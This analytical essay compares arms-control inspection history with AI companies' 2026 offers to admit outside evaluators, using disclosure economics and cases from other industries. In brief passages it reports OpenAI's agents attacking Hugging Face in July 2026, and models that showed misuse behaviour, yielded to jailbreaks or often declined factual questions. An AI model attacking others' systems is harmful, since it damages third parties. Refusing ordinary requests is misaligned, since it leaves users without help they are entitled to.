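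Access also has an upper limit, above which inspectors learn so much that their government would rather attack or out-arm the state it is inspecting than keep the agreement. Suppose that limit is *τ* = 0.75. If *G* is 30, the two states can agree on any level of access between 1/3 and 0.75. If *G* is 50, they cannot agree at all, because inspectors would need to see more than the host can safely show them.

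Without this danger, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. In the model, a state without an agreement stays closed to protect itself in a future conflict, not to hide its weapons programme, which the other side already assumes exists. Refusing inspection is therefore not always a sign of guilt.

### Saddam's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to check that it was giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, almost always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. His Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him, so anyone who investigated the concealment would also learn how he was protected. He had reason to fear this, since the United States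 was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mistook his refusals for evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which is a good reason not to want permanent inspectors. They therefore go too far in concluding that Iraq would have had no reason to turn inspectors away if giving them access had not endangered the regime.

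The paper's evidence from the years between the world wars is more convincing. The great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check on it. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors in factories, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers. Britain objected, partly because its military stocks were dangerously low. It had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the guarantee was worth. A government may therefore want to hide its weakness from friends as well as enemies.

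During the Cold War, satellites sometimes made inspectors unnecessary. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on American and Soviet missiles and bombers, with inspections that some of its own officials thought too risky. The talks failed. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos from space, and they signed SALT I without inspectors. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles because the satellites could see launchers.

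The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of it, since governments had other reasons to build weapons, such as expecting to use them.

### When does managed access help?

Inspectors are less of a threat if they can check compliance without seeing anything else. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the INF Treaty of 1987. The factory had made the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and went on making the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages, so American engineers developed a sensor that measured the second stage through the closed canister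 as each missile left the factory. It could identify an SS-20 while revealing almost nothing about an SS-25. The Soviets still watched the sensor closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

Chemical inspectors have used a similar method. *The OPCW at five* (Mathews, 2002) describes "blinded" instruments whose software reports only whether a relevant chemical is present.

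Both methods depend on a single measurable feature that separates what is forbidden from what is allowed. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans that differ greatly in this respect. Plants that produce bomb material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going near other military secrets. Turning the material into a weapon takes little space and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors checking a ban on it might have to search many military bases.

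An outside body can also help if it tells the other side only whether the host is complying. Both sides must then trust it to report cheating and to keep out spies, and the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to keep them out. Even data that looks harmless may reveal more later. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to AI and warns that a host must consider what a rival could infer from stored records with better methods of analysis.

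### Open Skies, 1955 and 1992

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and let each other photograph their whole territory from the air. According to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its revival, he wanted to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament and to lift the secrecy around its military activities.

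Khrushchev's reaction at the buffet that evening was "100 percent negative", as Bohlen (1955) recorded in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information both intelligence services already had, and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have paid a great many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

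The offer's terms were equal, but the flights would have revealed more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases and factories from maps, newspapers and travel, while much of the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the Soviet Union regarded the flights as espionage and believed that the United States had more to gain. A 1951 CIA estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote found that mutual inspections would give the United States more incidental information, because Soviet society was so closed, though the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research. Photographs could also have exposed Soviet weakness by showing that the Soviet Union had fewer bombers than American intelligence estimated.

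It is harder to say whether Eisenhower's offer was sincere. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad. Eisenhower's proposal doesn't fit this pattern neatly, and even Khrushchev told him he believed the offer was sincere. But the United States lost little when Moscow refused, because it was already developing the U-2 spy plane, which began photographing the Soviet Union without permission in July 1956.

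When President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, both countries had long been photographing each other from space, so flights would add much less to what each already knew. The old suspicion still hampered the talks that began in Ottawa in February 1990. Western governments wanted the aircraft to carry 12 types of sensor, but the Soviet delegation would accept only the simplest cameras. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990) complained that Washington had seen a chance to exploit its superior technology, which made its position look like intelligence-gathering rather than confidence-building.

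According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the Soviet Union stopped resisting the opening of its whole territory in November 1991, three months after the failed coup in Moscow. The first states signed the Treaty on Open Skies on 24 March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and twenty-five states eventually signed it.

The treaty addressed the inequality. Sensors had to use technology available to all members, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* explains. Cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres. BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, notes that teams from both sides flew together and processed the images jointly, so each side knew what the other had seen. In return, hosts had to accept flights at 72 hours' notice and could propose route changes only for safety reasons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's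 *Open Skies Treaty* (2017).

Eisenhower's offer failed mainly because the Soviet Union would have given up more than the United States. It was also too intrusive for the Soviet Union, given how little the United States knew in 1955. By 1992, satellites had left host countries with less to lose from inspection, and the treaty shared the benefits of observation among its members. The new government in Moscow also wanted better relations with the West. When those relations soured, the treaty's terms were not enough to keep either country in it, and the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

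### Biological laboratories and drug companies

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and revealed a secret biological weapons programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In 1990, under American and British pressure, Gorbachev invited both governments to visit the sites of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation Pasechnik had worked for. David Kelly, a British microbiologist and the only person to take part in all the visits that followed, calls the invitation "unilateral and unreserved" in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

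Within months, Soviet officials came to expect return visits to Western sites. Kelly thinks this reciprocity drew attention away from the Soviet programme and let Soviet officials make accusations of their own, though he accepts that it kept the process going. The long negotiations also gave the Soviet institutes time to clean up.

American and British visitors went to four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories and the aerosol test chambers, claiming that quarantine rules barred entry. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials denied it. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said special milling machines were for grinding salt.

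In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided commercial secrets were protected. But the visits came in batches of four, and later rules limited each one to two days. The parties also came to define a site by its legal status rather than its location. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, suspicious organisations shared the grounds with the listed plants, but Russia would let the visitors into them only if they gave up visits elsewhere.

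The visitors found hardened buildings for large-scale production, aerosol test chambers and space for filling weapons. This was good evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the convention after 1975. It could not establish whether Russia had since stopped, because a fermenter that produces anthrax can also produce vaccines. Inspections of biotechnology plants may be inconclusive for this reason, according to openDemocracy. Kelly regards Biopreparat as peripheral to the programme, and the best evidence about Russia's intentions was probably at its military laboratories, which Russia never let the visitors enter.

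Pfizer, the American drug company, resisted the Russian return visits. In February 1994 Russian inspectors asked to see its derelict wartime plant at Vigo, Indiana, and its working plant at Groton, Connecticut. Pfizer feared that they would learn its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly judges that the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer's business. The next month, Evans Medical in Liverpool handled the Russians' requests comfortably with help from a team of government advisers. Better preparation may explain the difference, but Evans may also have had less to lose.

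Kelly counts the American drug industry's hostility among the reasons why the United States, in July 2001, rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few states had expected the United States to reject both the draft and the negotiations themselves. Commercial secrets were only part of the reason. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme Coe and Vaynman cite, argue that the United States had opposed such inspections in the 1990s mainly to protect its own biological defence work.

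The three governments had adopted managed access in 1993, which limited recording and sampling. Kelly concludes that it failed because it needs a high level of cooperation. If a host covers a machine, visitors can judge only the host's reason for covering it, and these visitors had already heard about the salt. Each new restriction made them more suspicious.

The process ended in 1996, when the Americans did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister. The visits had confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, encouraged President Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and led to the dismantling of some equipment. But whatever Gorbachev himself intended, the offer was insincere in the most important respect, because the officials who carried it out set out to deceive the visitors. Kantajan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had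 escorted the visitors, confirmed this after he too defected. Pfizer also found the visits too intrusive, although this did more damage to the later protocol than to the visits.

### Iran's voluntary inspections

Ordinary IAEA safeguards focus on the nuclear material and plants that a country declares. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice. The host may limit what inspectors see to protect secrets, an arrangement called managed access, but must still let them resolve the question they came to investigate.

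Iran signed the protocol in December 2003, after the exposure of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. It promised to apply the protocol even before parliament ratified it, which parliament never did. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol within days. It resumed in January 2016 under a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, then stopped again in February 2021, almost three years after the United States had left the deal and begun restoring sanctions.

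The access was valuable while it lasted, but much of the protocol's value builds up slowly. The IAEA usually needs years of continuous access before it can conclude that a country has no hidden nuclear activities, and Iran withdrew both times before the agency had done so. Gaps in access are also hard to repair. After February 2021 Iran left some of the agency's cameras running but kept the recordings, offering to hand them over once sanctions ended. In June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had built, so returning inspectors would have no reliable count to start from.

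Ending inspections can be a warning, but only if a government with no plans to build a bomb would rarely do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other governments see a 10% chance that a country has decided to build a bomb, and that a country that had decided to would certainly end voluntary inspections. If a country without such plans would end them only 5% of the time, a withdrawal raises the estimate to 69%. If it would end them half the time, as a protest or to gain leverage, the estimate rises only to 18%. Iran was closer to the second case. It openly tied the inspections to the Security Council's involvement and to sanctions, so other governments could read each withdrawal as a bargaining move.

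Iran could also offer the same concession twice, in 2003 to try to keep the dispute away from the Security Council and in 2015 to get relief from sanctions. Ratifying the protocol would have made it much harder to offer the concession again. The 2015 deal tried to solve this problem by requiring Iran to seek ratification within eight years. But Iran's commitment was now conditional, and the United States, which could withdraw from its side of the bargain just as easily, left long before the eight years were up.

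The trade-off between transparency and security also shaped the terms of the 2015 deal with Iran. Coe and Vaynman point out that the deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because inspectors there could have helped an attacker choose targets. They overstate the contrast a little, since the deal had a procedure for settling disputes over access to suspicious sites within 24 days. They also considered the civilian plants fairly safe to open, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which inspectors had visited for years. Western intelligence had known about both plants before the inspectors arrived, so the bombing doesn't show that inspection helped the attackers. It may still make other governments more reluctant to open such sites.

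Iran's offer had some value, and it is hard to prove whether it was sincere. Its main defect was that Iran could withdraw it within days and had good reasons to keep that option.

### The offers that left no record

These three failures are easy to study because a president made one offer at a summit, a participant wrote about another, and an international agency reported regularly on the third. Most unsuccessful offers probably leave far fewer records. A diplomat may raise an idea in private and drop it after an unenthusiastic reply, or an official may never suggest it because a refusal seems certain. Treaties, by contrast, leave texts, inspection reports and office files. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, for example, draw their lessons from 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Such data can show how treaty inspections differ, but not why other offers never led to a treaty.

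Missing records of failed offers can make offers look far more successful than they are. Suppose governments make 100 offers and rivals accept 20. If historians can find records of all 20 successes but only 10 of the 80 failures, they will calculate a success rate of 67% instead of 20%.

Managed access can help hosts conceal what they are doing, as it did in the biological visits. Someone who studied only Johnson's safeguards offer, the visit to Pilcaniyeu and the INF Treaty might miss this and conclude that managed access produces agreement, because all three protected the host's secrets.

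The bias can also favour failures. Governments publicise some proposals because they expect a refusal, so the record may contain too many propaganda offers and too few serious ones that failed quietly. Coe and Vaynman reduce the problem by comparing failed negotiations with later, successful ones on similar weapons, such as the 1964 freeze and SALT I. But these were also formal negotiations between governments, and two pairs of cases can't show how often private offers fail.

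The reasons for a refusal are often undocumented. Researchers can document Saddam's fears for his own safety partly because they have access to captured recordings of his meetings with senior officials. Records of internal Soviet discussions are much harder to find, so explanations of Soviet refusals rely heavily on public statements and on what American officials believed at the time.

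## Does one company's offer lead other companies to accept audits?

Companies compete for staff, customers and favourable press, and Amodei expects this competition to spread good practices through the AI industry. By contrast, a government that opened its nuclear plants could embarrass a rival government but could not hire away its scientists. Other industries have tried voluntary codes and inspections, with mixed results. In September 2026 OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic's offer, but OpenAI was under so much other pressure that it is hard to tell how much the offer itself mattered.

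### Amodei's race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" push others to adopt it. A researcher might, for example, choose Anthropic over a competitor because Anthropic admits outside evaluators. Amodei says he asks such recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

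The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. Mowshowitz worries that candidates cite a practice partly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would make competitors overestimate how much recruits care about it. A competitor might still adopt the practice, but it would have less reason to keep it after learning that recruits cared less than it had thought.

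Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, is a better-documented example. Anthropic calls it the first policy of its kind, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. By early 2025 more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans. Many of them did so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so the governments that organised the summit deserve some of the credit. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. If other companies were following Anthropic's lead, they may now weaken their commitments too.

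Amodei accepts that the race works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Economic theory offers another reason to expect companies to follow. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will suspect a product is bad if the seller could easily prove it was good but doesn't.

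Suppose the quality of AI companies' safety practices is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality, but customers don't. Customers pay each company an amount equal to the quality they expect. A company can prove its quality by admitting an auditor.

If auditing is free and no company does it, customers pay every company 50, the average. Every company above 50 then gains by disclosing. Once those companies have disclosed, the rest average only 25, so every company above 25 discloses too. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

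Now suppose that disclosure costs 10 in staff time and leaked secrets. A company must be above 60 to gain by disclosing when everyone else is silent. When all those above 60 have disclosed, the silent companies average 30, so those above 40 disclose. The average then falls to 20, and those above 30 disclose. To find where this stops, let *t* be the quality above which companies disclose and *c* the cost. The silent companies are worth *t*/2 on average, and a company exactly at *t* is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent:

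*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

If disclosure costs 10, every company with quality above 20 discloses, but if it costs 50 or more, none does, because even a company of quality 100 would be left with at most 50, which it could get by staying silent.

In this model, a first mover can influence other companies by lowering the cost of disclosure. If it pays for evaluators' training and works out how to protect secrets, and this lowers everyone's cost from 50 to 30, the best 40% of companies will disclose. A first mover can also make other companies' silence more informative. Customers learn little from a company's failure to admit embedded evaluators if no company has ever admitted them, but they may start asking questions once a competitor does.

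### Which assumptions fail for AI companies?

Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) reviews research on healthcare, education and finance and reports that unravelling often doesn't happen. There are several reasons to expect it to be incomplete in AI too.

To begin with, customers have to care about the quality in question and notice when a company is silent about it. If a developer's agents attack someone else's computers, the developer's customers may lose nothing, so many will choose a model for its price and abilities. Others won't think about what silence means. Suppose half of the customers in the example assume that a silent company is simply average. If a silent company receives the average of what the two groups would pay, the condition becomes

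*t* − 10 = ½ × 50 + ½ × *t*/2

This gives *t* ≈ 47, so companies between 20 and 47 that would have disclosed now stay silent.

The model also assumes that companies know their own quality. Suppose disclosure is free, but half of the companies have nothing to disclose because they have never tested their safeguards properly, and customers can't tell which ones. The untested companies raise the average of the silent group, so a tested company with a poor result can hide among them. Tested companies stay silent if they score below *t*, the average of the silent group, which gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, or *t* ≈ 41. Admitting an embedded evaluator is also riskier than publishing a known result, because the company has to agree before anyone knows what the evaluator will find.

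Buyers may also disagree about what counts as good. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when a product has several attributes and customers value them differently, a company may withhold information even if disclosing it costs nothing. This is because more information can make customers more willing to switch, which forces competing companies to cut prices. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) argues that a company may prefer silence when it is unsure what its audience wants. An audit might find, for example, that a model refuses many borderline requests, which could reassure a government and put off a software firm.

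Even excellent companies sometimes see no need to disclose their quality. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2017) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while fairly good restaurants did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A developer that already has a strong reputation for safety might similarly see no need for an audit.

The argument that one AI company's offer will lead others to accept audits is weakest in assuming that a company either discloses everything or says nothing. A company could offer auditors a few months' access to one model, or access like an employee's. If customers can't tell the two apart, they will reward both equally, and companies will have little reason to offer the more demanding kind.

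### The critics' case

Mowshowitz argues that this weakening has already begun. He praises Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments but thinks neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. He expects other safety measures to have the same weakness. He writes that he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too.

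David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warns that oversight would let competitors get ahead. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for an industry regulator that he said Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would queue for approval like drivers at a licensing office, and that "China's gonna win if we do this." His worry is reasonable when applied to compulsory approval before release. It applies much less to the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, who can publish criticism but have no reported power to delay a model's release.

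Sacks also accuses the leading companies of seeking rules that suit them. In his reply to Amodei's September essay, quoted in Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), he called the plan a cartel and said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The column adds that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb easily and startups cannot. In a hypothetical example, a $20 million evaluation programme would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year, and 20% for one earning $100 million.

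The accusation about METR is based partly on money and family ties. The American Conservative reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Readers of METR's reports should know about these ties, but they are not evidence that METR has softened a finding.

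Critics of Anthropic gained a better argument in September, when the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Its head of federal affairs replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz judged that the federal standard offered in exchange was not very strong. He generally supports regulating AI, so his criticism carries more weight here than that of people who oppose most regulation.

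*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from the partisan newsletter Malone News, compares the AI companies to Chicago's meatpackers. The large packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because European countries had restricted American meat over sanitary concerns and inspection helped reopen those markets. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for it, and persuaded Congress to keep the cost on the Treasury. The newsletter presents this as big companies using regulation against small competitors. But the packers first wanted inspectors so they could regain foreign buyers, and losing those buyers put much more pressure on them than a few recruits explaining why they turned down a job would put on an AI company.

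Amodei's theory and his critics' both predict that OpenAI, as another leading company, would match Anthropic's offer. They differ on who should follow next. If researchers and customers reward openness, Google and Meta, which recruit from the same pool of researchers, should soon grant similar access. If the offer mainly protects the leaders, smaller companies and those that give their models away should resist it. By early December no other large developer was known to have promised employee-like access, but three months is too short to settle the question.

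### Chemical plants that promised to improve

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary code without real inspection. Its main trade association began Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of the industry (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members had to follow common rules on pollution and safety. The association drew up the programme at about the time Congress was considering amendments to the Clean Air Act (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*), so even this voluntary code was written under the threat of legislation. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government already distrust.

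*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the study compared about 1,500 companies, adjusting for plant size and products (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. In some later plant-level comparisons, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7–9% relative to that of non-members.

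A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it, because joining was easy and the association could not enforce the rules. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. The association did not require members to get outside certification until the 2000s. The White House Accord of September 2026 resembles the early programme in being voluntary and easy to join.

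### Reactors whose owners feared each other's mistakes

Peer inspection worked much better in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which included staff from other companies, spent about two weeks at each plant, watching operators work and interviewing them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how INPO graded the plants and revealed the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. A low grade embarrassed an executive in front of his peers and could raise his company's insurance costs.

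Safety improved. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. Federal regulators also became stricter after the accident, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO. But Rees explains convincingly why peer pressure worked. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a strong interest in how the others ran theirs.

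INPO also needed a regulator's backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the managers did little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment, and the top executives soon left.

AI companies face some of this common risk. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But most electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could show each other how they ran their plants without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and neither has a regulator that can shut it down the way the Commission shut down Peach Bottom.

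### Accounts that companies chose to have audited

Financial auditing is the best historical case for the race to the top. Dranove and Jin note that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required public companies to file audited accounts every year. But Benston (1973), in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market*, found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside auditors in 1926, and 94% did by 1934.

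Investors had a direct reason to want audits, because they lost money when accounts were false. *Investor Protection under Unregulated Financial Reporting* (Barton and Waymire, 2004) found that companies with better financial reporting suffered smaller share-price falls in the crash of October 1929. This fits the disclosure model, though well-run companies may have had both better accounts and steadier businesses.

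Part of the increase came from pressure by the exchange. In January 1933 it announced that it would require audits from companies applying for a listing, after the collapse of the Swedish financier Ivar Kreuger's business empire had exposed false accounts. Voluntary disclosure also left out what companies most wanted to hide. Nearly two-fifths of the companies Benston studied kept their sales figures secret before the 1934 Act. Market pressure can therefore make audits common while leaving companies to decide what the auditors may reveal.

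### What AI companies did with earlier promises

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing by outsiders, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

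In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company met each one. Two of them scored every case separately and agreed on 76% before discussing the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

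The companies that signed first averaged 69%, and those that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain the later signatories' lower scores. The paper suggests that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. Some commitments also made little sense for later signatories that don't mainly develop models. A company's willingness to sign the same document as its competitors was a poor guide to what it would do.

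Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

These scores measure public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information on only one of the eight commitments. A company with a low score may have kept its commitments without publishing the evidence. High scores can also mislead, since some companies met the commitment to label AI-generated images and audio because they made neither. The scores don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company that tested its models in 2024 might have done so anyway.

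At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, and that only Google DeepMind had provided some. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice.

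The companies' compliance then improved. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version and OpenAI's o1 before release. By then the institutes had hired specialists and agreed terms with the companies. The original promise was too vague to enforce, but it gave journalists a standard to judge the companies by and the institutes a reason to keep asking for access.

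OpenAI and Anthropic went further by each running its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outside safeguards relaxed, and publishing the results in August 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did well at prioritising instructions correctly but less well at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get round their safeguards). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* adds that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

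This exchange shows that direct competitors can examine each other and publish unflattering results. Like the presidential visits between Argentina and Brazil, it was reciprocal and limited. Each company tested the other's finished models from outside and learned little about its training or internal decisions. The tests took place before GPT-5 was available. The exchange also suggests that by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were already unusually willing to respond to each other, so OpenAI's reaction is weak evidence of how Meta or xAI would respond to a similar offer.

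### How much of the 2026 response can Anthropic take credit for?

Pressure on both companies grew steadily over the summer before Amodei made his offer. Staff at the leading developers had already petitioned for ways to slow AI down, and Amodei signed the petition, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) reports that safety researchers had resigned from both Anthropic and OpenAI, accusing the industry of racing towards superintelligence without adequate controls. One of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that drew 165 million views, according to Townhall. The early September dates below come from Malone News.

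| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **July** | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; staff at AI companies sign the petition |
| **21 July – 11 August** | METR and Redwood researchers examine OpenAI's monitoring on its premises |
| **4 September** | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| **8 September** | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| **9 September** | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
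| **12 September** | Amodei publishes his pledge; Altman promises to match it |
| **29 September** | Trump unveils the White House Accord |
| **16 November** | OpenAI announces its pilot; California sues OpenAI the same week |

OpenAI had let outside researchers work on its premises weeks before Amodei's essay. NPR also reports that both companies expanded their work with evaluators after the summer's incidents. OpenAI probably would have admitted more outsiders that autumn even if Anthropic had offered nothing.

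The offer and the response also had a common cause. Amodei gives the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for proposing to slow down, and the incident put even more pressure on OpenAI. When one event pushes two companies in the same direction, the company that acts second may seem to be following the first even if it would have acted anyway.

Altman's promise itself is much easier to trace to Anthropic. He made it within hours of Anthropic's offer and adopted Amodei's standard of employee-like access. None of the other pressures explains why he chose that day and that standard. The speed of his reply also suggests that OpenAI had not worked out what the promise would require, which would help explain why its November terms were so much narrower.

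Two days after the pledge, Altman said companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before giving the public more assurance, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*. He endorsed independent auditors and said he hoped other companies would learn from OpenAI's approach. By then he was trying to set an example for other companies as well as follow one, as Amodei's theory would predict, but a chief executive who expected new laws would also have had reason to do this before they passed.

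The Accord may have shaped the November pilot more than Anthropic did. OpenAI linked the pilot to the Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. California's lawsuit came too late to have prompted the pilot, because OpenAI had already said in an October post, quoted by CNBC, that it was finalising contracts with assessors. Tom's Guide reported in early October that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies across the industry, so OpenAI was already facing a federal inquiry as well.

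How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on what would have happened without its offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had a 60% chance of admitting embedded evaluators by the end of 2026 without the offer and an 80% chance with it. Out of 100 such cases, OpenAI would admit evaluators in 80, including 60 in which it would have done so anyway, so the offer would have made the difference in a quarter of the 80. Now suppose that Altman had a 5% chance of promising employee-like access that month without the offer and a 50% chance with it. The offer would then have made the difference in 90% of the cases in which he made the promise.

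The real probabilities are unknown, but the evidence supports a similar contrast. Anthropic's offer was probably the main reason OpenAI promised employee-like access, and one of several reasons it let more evaluators in. There is little sign so far that the offer changed what other companies did. Mediafax reports that Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal, but Google's only known new promise was to sign the Accord, which several of its competitors signed at the same White House meeting.

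## What must inspectors be able to see and publish for a pledge to be credible?

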